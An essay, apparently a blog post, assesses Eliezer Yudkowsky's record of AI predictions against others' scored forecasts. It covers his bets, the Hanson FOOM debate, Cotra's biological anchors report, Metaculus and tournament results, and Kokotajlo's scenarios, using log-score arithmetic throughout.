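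The AlphaGo bet is more damaging. He staked thousands of dollars against AlphaGo winning its most famous match, five years before he wrote that people who agreed with Christiano get "caught flatfooted by AlphaGo". He said he was betting on the same side as the superforecasters of the Good Judgment Project, so his judgement was no worse than that of some very good forecasters, but it doesn't seem to have been better. His loss is compatible with Zack Davis's suggestion that AlphaGo convinced Yudkowsky about deep learning. On that account, he learned from the surprise faster than other people did, which is a real skill, but a different one from predicting AlphaGo's win.

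Yudkowsky's 2008 bet is the one closest to his main claim. He took $10 and would owe $1,000 if someone built a superintelligence carelessly and the world survived. Leaving interest aside, the bet made sense for him only if he thought the chance of that was below 1%. He has held this strong opinion for a long time, but nobody can score the bet in his favour, because no one will be left to record the result if he is right, and the bet never resolves if nobody builds a superintelligence.

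Yudkowsky can give precise odds when he wants to, as he did in a bet about UFOs. In 2023 a LessWrong user offered to pay people immediately if they agreed to pay back a much larger sum should LessWrong users come to accept, within five years, that some UFOs were aliens, time travellers or something equally strange. Yudkowsky took the bet at 150 to 1, which implies a probability below 0.7%. He added a condition that only UFOs seen before 19 July 2023 would count, in case a secret AI project produced new ones. A win would be weak evidence of skill. If his opponent gave the strange explanations a 10% chance, Yudkowsky's forecast would score only about 0.14 bits better than his opponent's.

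A supporter might also mention that he bought stocks on 23 March 2020, the day the American stock market reached its pandemic low. A randomly chosen trading day has about a 1 in 250 chance of being the year's lowest, so a purchase announced in advance as his one attempt to call the bottom would provide about eight bits of evidence. Without such an announcement, it is much weaker evidence, because people remember perfectly timed purchases and forget the others. An Econlib post on the same crash pointed to his tweet from 17 February, shortly before prices fell. The post also reported that by mid-March Yudkowsky, who had long believed that markets are efficient, was wondering whether they stop being efficient in certain unusual events.

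Yudkowsky has little record on forecasting sites. In the comments on *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records*, Jotto999 said in 2022 that he wasn't aware of Yudkowsky having a Metaculus profile. Yudkowsky has an account on Manifold, but its profits are only a rough guide to skill, because they also depend on how much time a trader spends there and which questions he picks. A single trade shows only that he thought the price was too high or too low, not what probability he would have given.

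## Can old debates and essays count as a track record?

When Christiano offered to bet with him in 2021, Yudkowsky pointed instead to his old debate with Robin Hanson, which he said had gone well for him in hindsight. In an essay that December, he argued that the best-known forecast of AGI put its arrival too late, and later events have mostly supported him. Neither debater was scored, and Yudkowsky gave no forecast of his own in the essay, but the texts survive and readers have compared them with events.

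### What Yudkowsky and Hanson predicted

Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson argued on the blog Overcoming Bias in 2008, debated in person in 2011 and wrote further pieces until 2013. Both thought machine intelligence would probably arrive this century and would matter enormously. They disagreed about whether one small project could suddenly outgrow the rest of the world.

Yudkowsky expected an AI to "go FOOM", improving its own intelligence until, within weeks or hours, it was far ahead of everything else. He pictured "a brain in a box in a basement", built by a small team that had found a few deep insights. Hanson expected a whole economy of AIs and companies to improve together, because new technologies usually advance through thousands of small improvements that spread between firms.

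Christiano went through the debate in 2022, in the comments on *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records*. A longer review followed in 2023, *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, which took predictions from about 700 pages of posts and transcripts. The main disagreements look like this today:

| Question | Yudkowsky | Hanson | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will one design handle many kinds of task? | Yes | AI will need much more engineering for each domain | Yudkowsky closer: one language model can write, program and do mathematics |
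| Which comes first, AI or emulations (scanned human brains run on computers)? | AI | Emulations, by a small margin | Yudkowsky closer |
| Is Cyc, a hand-built database of facts, a promising route to AI? | No | Yes | Yudkowsky right |
| Will improvements spread between projects? | Mostly not | Yes, as designs converge | Hanson closer: most leading systems use the same basic design, the transformer |
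| Does AI need huge computing power? | No, insight matters far more | Hardware matters a great deal | Hanson closer |
| Can a small team build the decisive system? | Yes | Very unlikely | Open, but large companies lead |
| Will AI pass quickly through the human range of ability? | Yes | No, progress will be gradual | Slower than Yudkowsky suggested |

### Where Yudkowsky came out ahead

Christiano thought Yudkowsky had clearly won on how far AI would get, and that Hanson looked "unusually bad". He was particularly scornful of Hanson's method for estimating that human-level AI was about 300 years away. Hanson asked researchers how much of the distance to human ability their field had covered in the past twenty years. Melanie Mitchell said 5% for reasoning by analogy, which implies 400 years for the full distance. Murray Shanahan said 10% for representing knowledge, which implies 200 years.

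Christiano tested this on an OpenAI language model, using ten letter puzzles of the kind Mitchell had worked on, and it got nine right. Hanson has since shortened his estimate, but by less than other people have. According to *Robin Hanson AI X-Risk Debate Highlights and Analysis*, he later said that AGI could take a hundred years.

Hanson's clearest miss was his prediction about Cyc. Its founder, Douglas Lenat, believed that AIs learn slowly because they know so little, so his team typed in facts by hand, and the database now holds about 25 million. Hanson predicted that AIs able to use Cyc would come well before AIs able to use ordinary human writing. Zack Davis pointed out that language models had falsified this. Yudkowsky had dismissed nearly all of Cyc as "bogus", arguing that linking the word "Bob" to the word "engineer" doesn't give a program any understanding of either. By 2011 Hanson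 had conceded that Cyc might have too little information or store it in the wrong form.

### Where he came out behind

Yudkowsky roughly estimated that a human-level mind could run on a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps even from 1996. Hanson said that AI succeeds when hardware becomes cheap enough for people to apply old methods more vigorously. That is a fair description of how deep learning took off in 2012, when researchers ran a large neural network on graphics chips. The computing power used in AI has grown enormously since.

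In a later discussion with the AI researcher Richard Ngo, Yudkowsky answered that AI has needed so much computing because of the "cognitive limitations of the researchers", not because of a basic fact about computer science. He could be right that a much more efficient AI is possible. But anyone forecasting AI in 2008 had to predict what researchers would do, and he had no reason to expect them to become much cleverer.

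Christiano wrote that the idea of nine people taking over the world with AI looked "even more improbable and crazy" than it had in 2008. Habryka disagreed, saying that OpenAI had only about 30 employees when it released GPT-2 and perhaps 60 for GPT-3, and that small software teams often beat very large ones. Christiano replied that fewer than ten people had built GPT-2, but that GPT-2 was nowhere near taking over the world. Ten months later, Davis counted 290 names on GPT-4's contributor list, some of them in legal and product roles. Habryka accepted this as evidence against his view, though he still expected small groups to stay within about a year of the leaders.

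The dispute about the human range comes from Yudkowsky's claim that the gap between a village idiot and Einstein is tiny compared with the gap between the idiot and a chimpanzee. If so, an AI that reached the idiot's level should soon pass Einstein's. A commenter defended the claim by pointing out that Einstein's brain can't have had more than about twice an ordinary person's computing power. Christiano guessed that it had only 10% more, but said the prediction was about how long AI would take to go from mediocre to excellent performance. He said the prediction was doing badly in one field after another.

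AI has spent several years in that range. In early 2026 the best systems could do most tasks that take a person seconds and many that take hours, and were approaching tasks that take a day. Yudkowsky can fairly reply that his "weeks or hours" referred to an AI already able to improve itself, and that in the debate he allowed "some number of years" to reach that point. The main question of the debate is still open, because nobody has yet built an AI that improves itself in the way he described.

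### Two judges, two winners

Christiano and the 2023 reviewer agree on most of the individual items but reach different conclusions. Christiano thought Yudkowsky's overall view in 2008 was better than Hanson's, while the reviewer put Hanson slightly ahead, mainly because computing power seemed at least as important as Cyc. A reader who cares most about whether AI would be a big deal will side with Christiano, and one who cares about how companies build it will probably side with the reviewer. Questions and a scoring rule agreed in advance would have settled how much each item counted.

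Readers sometimes disagree even about a single item. The reviewer called Hanson the "clear winner" on whether AIs could share what they had learned, because engineers can adapt a language model to handle images, or merge two related image generators by averaging their internal numbers. Another LessWrong user gave the item to Yudkowsky, arguing that developers mostly retrain their systems from scratch and that no language model can directly absorb another's internal knowledge.

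People also remember old debates inaccurately. Yudkowsky told Ngo that reality had turned out to be "far to the Eliezer side of Eliezer", because GPT-3 had a simple design and worked across many subjects. He recalled telling Hanson that humans design cars without having a "Car Design Cortex". The reviewer searched the collected debate for "car", "automobile" and "cortex" and couldn't find the argument. In the debate, Yudkowsky said that a human-level AI would be able to work in many fields, but he didn't clearly say that its design would be simple. He may have made the argument elsewhere.

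Even if he did, an outcome beyond his own position is only a partial success. If Hanson predicts 2, Yudkowsky predicts 10 and the answer is 20, Yudkowsky is closer but still badly wrong. He has partly admitted this, saying he was unpleasantly surprised by how little complexity a general system needed, and that he could now imagine AI passing human level without the self-improvement he had once thought necessary. That weakens the reasoning behind his basement scenario, though it doesn't make AI look safer.

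### The biological anchors forecast

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report for Open Philanthropy estimated when somebody could afford to train a "transformative" AI, meaning one with at least as much effect on the world as the industrial revolution. She put the chance at roughly 10% by 2031 and 50% by 2052. Her method compares two quantities:

- the computing needed to train such an AI, for which she took a weighted average of several guesses based on biology, such as the computing done by a human brain;
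- the effective computing available each year, which grows as companies spend more, chips get cheaper and better algorithms get more out of each chip.

The forecast date is when the available computing power reaches the required amount. Yudkowsky thought the biological comparisons were useless for forecasting, and that some new approach to AI would make the calculation irrelevant. He also thought the dates were too late.

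Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, reviewed the report in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026). By then most forecasts of AGI ranged from the late 2020s to the 2040s, so he agreed that the report's forecast of the 2050s looked too late. But he found that most of the method had worked. Progress since 2020 had come largely from building giant data centres, and Cotra had been close on spending and chip prices.

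Her main error was underestimating how fast algorithms would improve. She had relied mostly on one study, which found that the computing needed to match a 2012 image-recognition system had halved about every 16 months, an improvement by a factor of about 1.7 a year. She thought progress towards transformative AI would be slower, so she reduced the figure to about 1.3. The actual figure was about 3.0, apparently because researchers make much faster progress on hard problems at the frontier than on an old, easy one. Because of this and some smaller errors, she expected effective computing to grow by a factor of 3.6 a year, when it actually grew by a factor of 10.7.

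A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Alexander describes the distance to be covered as about twelve orders of magnitude, a factor of a trillion. At a constant rate of growth, covering it would take

12 ÷ log₁₀ 3.6 ≈ 22 years at the expected rate, or 12 ÷ log₁₀ 10.7 ≈ 12 years at the actual one.

The full model is more complicated but responds in the same way. Tom Davidson's 2023 version, which allowed for AI speeding up AI research, gave a median of 2043. When John Crox put the newer growth figures into it in 2025, it gave 2030.

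Alexander's verdict on Yudkowsky is mixed. No new approach had overturned the calculation by early 2026, and Alexander did not think the recent technique of letting models reason for longer before answering was a big enough change to count. But Yudkowsky had also argued that if current methods were going to take until the 2050s, researchers would probably find better ones first. AI could therefore arrive early either because current methods worked quickly or because something replaced them. Alexander thinks current methods worked quickly, and calls the argument "basically on the mark".

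Yudkowsky deserves credit for the direction, but he did not find the mistake. The blogger Nostalgebraist came closer by noticing how little evidence supported the figure for algorithms, although his main objection was about something else. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, had two more years of data and predicted that algorithms would improve faster than Cotra assumed. Kokotajlo thought that earlier forecasters who started from the brain's computing power, the tradition Yudkowsky was attacking, had done "much better than Yudkowsky".

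### What a better forecast would have earned

The argument returned on LessWrong in 2025, after Yudkowsky mocked what he called Open Philanthropy's doctrine of AGI in 2050. One user said it was bad manners for Yudkowsky to criticise people for making clear predictions when he had published none himself. Another replied that his "well before 2050" remark implied a median of 2045 at the latest and more likely about 2040, so he had made a prediction, though a vague one.

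A friend of Cotra's, who disclosed the friendship, worked out roughly how many points he could claim. Cotra had given about 15% to AGI before 2036, and perhaps 10% to the years from 2025 to 2036. People with short timelines might have given those years 40%. If AGI does arrive then, they beat her by log₂ (40 ÷ 10) = 2 bits, which the friend called a couple of bits and not "massive outperformance". The same figures also show what happens if it doesn't:

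| | Cotra (10%) | Short timelines (40%) | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI arrives between 2025 and 2036 | −3.32 bits | −1.32 bits | Short timelines, by 2 bits |
| It does not | −0.15 bits | −0.74 bits | Cotra, by 0.58 bits |

Even someone certain that AGI would arrive in those years could beat Cotra by only 3.3 bits, because she gave those years a 10% chance. Some people with short timelines would do worse than the table suggests, because they had put substantial probability on AGI arriving before 2025.

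These numbers are rough. Another user looked up the report's own curve, which gave a 17% chance that training would be affordable by 2036, not that anyone would have finished it by then. Still, the calculation is a useful correction to arguments that compare only medians. Cotra's distribution was so wide that she loses little if AGI comes early, even though comparing 2052 with 2035 makes her look badly wrong. A third user made the same point with life expectancy. In 1990 a 52-year-old American woman could expect to live until about 2020, but that didn't mean insurers were predicting she would die that year.

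Yudkowsky had not given a median date himself, so that user tried to infer one. In December 2022 Yudkowsky had written that a child conceived that day might have "a fair chance" of living to see kindergarten, and on Manifold he had bet on AI wiping out humanity by 2030 at prices of up to 40%. From these and similar remarks, the user guessed a median of 2029, with a very wide range on both sides. But in the same December 2022 message, Yudkowsky had also guessed that AGI would take "surprisingly long from here", so another reader could easily have come up with 2035.

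An older document makes it harder to say when Yudkowsky began to expect AGI sooner than other people did. In 2017, the year after AlphaGo's famous match, MIRI reported that its researchers disagreed about timelines but collectively gave "medium-to-high probability" to scenarios without AGI by 2035. MIRI doesn't seem to have published the individual estimates, so Yudkowsky may have expected AGI much sooner than his colleagues did, but we can't tell without a dated estimate from him.

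### Garfinkel's list of failures

Informal evidence can also count against him. In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, where he argued against giving Yudkowsky's estimates special weight, Garfinkel listed six examples of what he saw as overconfidence or a failure to admit it. Two are from before 2003, when Yudkowsky expected planet-destroying nanotechnology by 2010 and thought his own small team would probably build a superhuman AI at about the same time. The other four are less clear:

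- **The Hanson debate.** Garfinkel thought Yudkowsky had given weak reasons for an extreme prediction, that a small program on modest hardware would abruptly multiply the world's economic output.
- **The early case for AI risk.** Yudkowsky recalls putting the chance of doom at around 50% in the early 2010s, when the published arguments still had important gaps.
- **Coherence arguments.** In 2016 he leaned on theorems about rational choice to predict how advanced AIs would behave. Critics such as the AI researcher Rohin Shah think the theorems imply little or nothing about this.
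- **Not admitting mistakes.** Garfinkel had not seen him take this record into account in public.

The second and third are disagreements about arguments, and no event has yet shown who was right. Garfinkel himself says they carry weight only for readers who accept the criticisms.

In the Hanson example, Garfinkel writes that Yudkowsky thought output could plausibly grow by twenty orders of magnitude in little more than a week, once an AI had developed the relevant nanotechnology. He adds in a footnote that Hanson had brought up that number, and that Yudkowsky answered that it "doesn't sound right" except for the final stage after nanotechnology. Garfinkel doesn't present the figure as Yudkowsky's median estimate, and he is right that even ten orders of magnitude would be an extreme prediction.

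A commenter challenged Bensinger to name one specific prediction that Yudkowsky had admitted getting wrong. Bensinger quoted Yudkowsky saying that he had not foreseen AlphaGo and had lost money betting against it, and the commenter withdrew the claim.

Garfinkel called his examples "cherry-picked" in a heading. He thinks cherry-picking is usually wrong even if the writer admits it, but fair when the person being discussed is already highly respected and often draws attention to his own successes. He later explained in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* that some years earlier he had read old papers, blog posts and mailing lists to learn the history of the field. His impression was that Yudkowsky's record, and to some extent that of the people around him, was worse than he had realised. He regretted not describing this in the original post, since readers need to know how he found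 the examples to judge how typical they are.

### Is it fair to count only the failures?

Bensinger objected when Jotto999, who had refused to count Yudkowsky's informal successes, shared Garfinkel's list. He cited the chemist Linus Pauling, who made great discoveries but also made bad arguments for taking huge doses of vitamin C. Most people would count both in Pauling's track record, though neither was a probability forecast. Bensinger could accept a narrower meaning of "track record", but only if critics also applied it to bad predictions.

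Jotto999 replied that Yudkowsky's own boasts justified looking for his mistakes. The charge of one-sidedness would make more sense, he argued, if Yudkowsky had been modest about his forecasts. Jotto999 also denied that informal evidence was worthless. He had considered including Yudkowsky's lost bets in his essay but left them out to keep it focused.

Jotto999 is right that if someone boasts that he reliably sees things coming, a critic can rebut him by citing a few clear misses, however the critic found them. But Bensinger is right that the misses can't show more than that. Neither a critic's selection of failures nor Yudkowsky's own list of successes shows how well he predicts compared with other people.

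Choosing which examples to count has a large effect. If a good forecaster is right 80% of the time and a poor one 50%, and each made 40 old predictions, we would expect about 8 failures from the good forecaster and 20 from the poor one. A critic who picks out six failures could have found them in either record.

| How the critic found six failures | Chance if the forecaster is good | Chance if poor | Evidence that the forecaster is poor |
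|---|---|---|---|
| Picked six predictions at random, and all were wrong | 0.006% | 1.6% | about 8 bits |
| Searched all 40 for at least six failures | 84% | nearly 100% | about 0.25 bits |

Six failures found by searching for them are almost worthless as evidence, even though they look as damning as six found without a search, because even a good forecaster would usually have that many. The same is true of six successes picked by an admirer. The 2023 review reduced this problem by judging both debaters on one set of documents, though it warns that it may have missed some predictions.

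### Surprise without calibration

The reviewer also sensibly judged statements without probabilities by asking who would have been more surprised by what happened. Language models that learned from ordinary text would have astonished someone who believed Hanson about Cyc, and the data centres would have astonished someone who believed Yudkowsky about computing power. When the answer is this clear, an old debate is evidence about whose view was more accurate on that point.

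Old debates and essays work less well as a track record when their predictions could mean several things. A reader of the review distinguished the skill of forecasters from that of astrologers, who write things that later readers will probably interpret as correct. The reader suggested that if people are still arguing after the event about what a prediction meant, it may have been astrology. Davis had similarly argued in 2022 that explaining afterwards why the outcome was less surprising under one's own view is hardly more difficult than defending that view in the first place.

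Informal evidence is weakest on calibration, which both Yudkowsky's claims and Garfinkel's charge of overconfidence depend on. As with his guess about nanotechnology, nobody knows what probability he gave to "a brain in a box in a basement". If it never happens, a forecast of 55% would receive a logarithmic scoring penalty of 1.2 bits, and one of 95% would receive 4.3. His confident tone suggests something nearer 95%, but it isn't precise enough to score.

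Publishing numbers also makes mistakes more useful. Cotra and Davidson wrote down their assumptions, so Alexander could trace Cotra's error to a single figure, and Crox could correct the growth rates and rerun Davidson's version of the model. If Yudkowsky's 2021 median was also wrong, in either direction, nobody else can find out which of his assumptions caused the error.

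## How well have scored forecasters predicted AI?

Yudkowsky's 2022 posts were about other people's forecasts, which anyone can check. Metaculus forecasters have done better than guessing on AI questions that have resolved. Most groups that have forecast AI since 2022 expected it to improve more slowly than it did, although one team that published a detailed scenario expected faster progress than occurred.

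### Metaculus and its own AI questions

In May 2023, Metaculus staff Peter Mühlbacher, Peter Scoblic and Will Aldred published an analysis of the site's record on AI to rebut a claim that the community's AI forecasts were "near chance" (Metaculus, 2023). The analysis covered all the resolved questions in the site's AI categories: 64 yes-or-no questions, with 10,497 forecasts from 2,052 people, and 88 questions about a number or a date, with 13,683 forecasts from 1,114 people.

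| | Yes-or-no questions (Brier score) | Numbers and dates (CRPS) |
|---|---|---|
| Community prediction | 0.207 | 0.096 |
| Metaculus Prediction | 0.182 | 0.103 |
| Someone who knows nothing | 0.25 | 0.172 |

Lower scores are better in both columns. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) treats a forecast of a date as many yes-or-no forecasts ("by 2025?", "by 2026?" and so on) and averages their Brier scores. The Metaculus Prediction combined the same forecasts differently, giving more weight to people with good records and pushing the result towards 0% or 100%. The person who knows nothing answers 50% to every yes-or-no question and spreads probability evenly over the allowed range on the others.

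On yes-or-no questions about AI, the Metaculus community did about as well as someone who says 71% every time and is right 71% of the time. That is clearly better than a coin flip, but a forecaster with good foresight about AI could do much better. It is also much worse than the community's Brier score of 0.108 across all topics in 2021. Mühlbacher and colleagues suspect the reason is that AI questions are harder.

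They also set a low bar, since any informed person should beat someone who knows nothing. A reader pointed out that Metaculus had an obvious conflict of interest in grading itself. Many of the questions were about laws, funding or company strategy, so a good score on them doesn't necessarily show an understanding of how fast AI improves.

These scores don't show whether the forecasters expected too much or too little progress. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (2023) summarises a July 2021 analysis of 64 resolved AI questions, which found "weak but ultimately inconclusive evidence of bias towards faster progress". Up to 2021, the forecasters had if anything expected AI to progress faster than it did, which is the opposite of Yudkowsky's complaint.

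### The tournament of 2022

The evidence that forecasters were slow comes mainly from the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), where Philip Tetlock is chief scientist. In 2022 it ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a four-month contest about threats to humanity. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 80 superforecasters (people with top scores in earlier tournaments) and 89 experts took part. The organisers wanted accurate forecasts and arguments that improved other people's forecasts. Participants stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

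By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. Four of them concerned tests of AI's abilities, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities that each group had put on what happened:

| What happened | Superforecasters | Experts in the field |
|---|---|---|
| AI's score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
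| AI's score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| AI's score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups predicted slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were much further off. If we treat the four rows as independent yes-or-no events, the experts gave roughly 65 times as much probability to the whole set of outcomes, a lead of about six bits. The real lead is smaller because all four results depended largely on language models getting better at reasoning.

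Across all 38 questions, though, the two groups were about equally accurate, partly because the superforecasters came closer on climate technology. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, while the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines captured 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while the superforecasters had predicted 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million.

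On all six of these questions, the experts expected more technological progress than the superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate. Someone who always expects faster progress than the crowd does would have done well on the Olympiad question and badly on the hydrogen one, so being right about AI's speed isn't enough to show good judgement in general.

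FRI also compared the participants with two mechanical rules, one that assumes nothing will change and one that extends the current trend. Individual forecasters didn't beat either rule. The rules had an advantage because many questions were about unlikely events, which didn't happen, or about quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median didn't clearly beat extending the trend.

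### Forecasts made since late 2024

FRI now runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly surveys AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and superforecasters. In late 2025 it asked them how well the best AI would do on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The median expert expected a score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, FRI concluded that the median expert was probably "substantially underestimating" progress.

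A commenter there pointed out that the hard set had only 15 problems. A score of 14% is about two problems and 33% is five, so the experts' four-year error rests on a difference of three problems. Before GPT-5.2, the four best models had each solved only one, for a total of three different problems. This makes the jump less dramatic, but the forecast was still wrong, because the experts hadn't expected AI to get that far until 2030.

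Other questions gave similar results. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts, including his own, with what happened. Superforecasters and the general public had predicted the slowest progress, and AI experts were somewhat more accurate. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the two companies had passed $100 billion by July. Heads of AI companies were mostly a little too optimistic. Developments they predicted in six months usually took between six and eighteen.

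Todd also found that most forecasters correctly expected that AI would not yet have a large effect on employment or economic output. They underestimated the technology more than its effects on the wider economy.

A different crowd did better on AI's abilities. The AI Digest, a website about AI progress, asked its readers to forecast 2025, and 421 replied. Most had worked in or studied AI, usually for five years or less. Half expected machines that outperform people at every task by 2030, and three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. On both points they were closer to Yudkowsky than most people are. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* gives their results:

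| | At the time of the survey | Median forecast for 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (computer security tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

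Two of the five test forecasts were almost exact, two were too low and one was too high. The task was easier than the table suggests, because OpenAI's o3 had already raised the FrontierMath score to 24% before some people answered. Still, a crowd with short timelines forecast these tests fairly well and did not consistently overestimate or underestimate progress. It badly underestimated revenue, which was nearly double its forecast.

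### Kokotajlo's two scenarios

Daniel Kokotajlo, who had defended Yudkowsky's reaction to Gato, took more risks with his own predictions. In August 2021 he published *What 2026 Looks Like*, a story of how AI would develop in each year up to 2026. He gave few probabilities, so it isn't a scored record as defined earlier, but he was specific enough for other people to grade him. *Evaluating "What 2026 Looks Like" So Far* (2025) covers the first three years:

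| Year | Right | Partly right or unclear | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| All three (sum of the rows) | 19 | 9 | 7 |

One person did the grading in about an hour, mostly by intuition, and had to decide which sentences counted as predictions. One that counted was "the hype is building". Metaculus would not accept grading this loose. But the grader tried to include every prediction, so the result is much more informative than a list of someone's best or worst guesses.

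In *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, Collier (2026) went through the story with Kokotajlo. Kokotajlo had foreseen that companies would stop relying on ever larger models and let them work for longer before answering, and that 2026 would be the year of the AI assistant. He was wrong about a flood of AI propaganda and about new factories easing the chip shortage. He had said that hundreds of millions of people would regularly talk to chatbots in 2026, and by his account billions do.

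Several of his errors were in expecting events later than they happened. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* notes that the United States restricted chip exports to China in late 2022, though he had expected this in mid-2024, and that AI beat people at the board game Diplomacy about three years before he said it would. The grader also thought he had underestimated AI's abilities.

His next scenario, *AI 2027*, which he wrote with Eli Lifland and others and published in April 2025, erred the other way. It describes AI taking over the work of programmers in early 2027 and becoming superintelligent by the end of that year. The AI Futures Project's self-assessment, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), estimated that measurable progress had gone at about 65% of the pace the scenario predicted.

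The figure depends on the averaging method. Weighting the 15 numerical predictions equally gives a mean pace of 75% and a median of 84%. The forecasters preferred to average over categories, because seven of the predictions were about computing power and would have dominated the result. That reason is sensible, and the choice made their own forecast look worse.

The forecasters missed some individual predictions by a wide margin. They predicted that the top score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best system reached 74.5%. They also overestimated how much AI was speeding up research, mainly because their estimate for early 2025 was too high. OpenAI's revenue slightly exceeded their forecast. In July 2026 they revised the overall figure to about 75%, and in August the AI Futures Project put it at 70–90%.

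In the AXRP podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said the scenario's timing was similar to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. If progress continued at 65% of the predicted pace, the events the scenario sets in 2027 would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. That error of at most about a year and a half is much smaller than the gap of more than twenty years between *AI 2027* and Cotra's 2020 median.

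### Does skill at short range carry over to decades?

Jotto999 argued that if anyone can forecast AI thirty years ahead, it is probably someone with a good record on three-year forecasts. No one can test this directly yet, because nobody has scored a large set of thirty-year AI forecasts. The indirect evidence gives his argument little support, though it doesn't refute it.

Good forecasters see further ahead than ordinary ones, but only by months. A 2015 study by the psychologist Barbara Mellers and colleagues, described in Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, found that superforecasters predicted events 300 days ahead as reliably as regular forecasters did 60 days ahead. That is an impressive gain, but AGI questions often concern dates ten or more years away.

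Accuracy also falls as predictions look further ahead. The grader marked 78% of Kokotajlo's predictions for 2022 as fully right, but only 50% for 2023 and 44% for 2024. With two points for a correct prediction and one for a partly correct one, he averaged about 1.3 out of 2 over the three years. On the same scale, the research group Arb gave Isaac Asimov 0.82 for predictions made an average of 36 years ahead. Kokotajlo is a forecaster and Asimov was a science-fiction writer, so the longer time span may not be the only reason for the gap.

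The 2022 tournament provides the most direct evidence. FRI divided the participants into quarters by their accuracy on the 38 resolved questions and compared what each quarter believed about catastrophes by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and these beliefs were all close to zero. Because the best scorers didn't consistently lean one way, a reader can't settle the argument about AI risk by siding with whoever scored best up to 2025. The result doesn't show that accurate people are bad at long-range forecasting, since nobody knows yet who is right about 2100.

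The AI Digest survey had a similar result for timelines. People who expected fully capable machines by 2030 scored about the same as people who expected them later, and the small difference in favour of longer timelines wasn't statistically significant. Epoch AI suggests this is because someone can think AGI is decades away, as Ege Erdil of Mechanize has argued, and still expect AI to do well on next year's tests. They may think the tests measure little of what AGI would need, and one-year questions about test scores don't show who is right about that.

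Ajeya Cotra's record also suggests that the two skills are only loosely connected. She came third of the 421 people in the survey, but *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* estimates that her 2020 report put AGI about twenty years too late. By 2022, she had already moved her own median forward to 2040. She may have improved as a forecaster, and one person's record can't prove much.

Skill may not transfer well between subjects either. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, observes that Kokotajlo's technical predictions mostly held up but his political and cultural ones mostly didn't. *AI 2027* also predicted that China would merge its AI laboratories by mid-2026, which hasn't happened. Nardo expects politics and economics to matter more from now on, and nobody can forecast those by extending a line on a graph. The same worry applies to Yudkowsky's prediction of what a superintelligence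 would do.

The tournament's next questions resolve in 2030. FRI will then be able to check whether the people who were most accurate up to 2025 were also most accurate over eight years. One question is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%, so if he does, the experts will outscore the superforecasters by more than three bits on that question.

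### Were Yudkowsky's unstated numbers any better?

The tournament and the expert panel support Yudkowsky's complaint that forecasters are slow to see where AI is heading. They are weaker evidence against the Metaculus community, which he mocked, because the superforecasters of 2022 were a different group. The Metaculus community's early errors seem to have leaned towards overestimating progress, and its AGI dates have moved both earlier and later.

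Even where a crowd underestimated AI progress, someone who expected faster progress could have been further from the truth. *AI 2027* missed the mid-2025 score on SWE-bench Verified by 10.5 percentage points, while a forecast of no progress would have missed by 2.5. In his 2022 remarks, Yudkowsky didn't say how much more progress he expected than the crowd did.

The people who corrected for the crowd's slowness often did so by trusting trends. Todd thinks his forecasts were too low partly because he only half believed the faster progress since 2024 would last. Kokotajlo said he got the model sizes in his 2021 story by extending trends he had seen in Cotra's work. Relying on trends is closer to Christiano's way of forecasting than to Yudkowsky's.

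Yudkowsky gave one forecast that we can compare with the tournament's. He put at least 16% on AI being capable of Olympiad gold by the end of 2025, while the superforecasters put 2.3% and the experts 8.6%. The terms were not identical, but taken at face value, he beat the superforecasters by 2.8 bits and the experts by 0.9. He also gave his figure about a year before they settled on theirs, so he had less evidence. This supports his claim better than his one-bit win over Christiano does, although it comes from a single question. He doesn't seem to have published forecasts for the other three tests, on which the superforecasters were also far too low.

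## How much should people defer to a thinker without a scored record?

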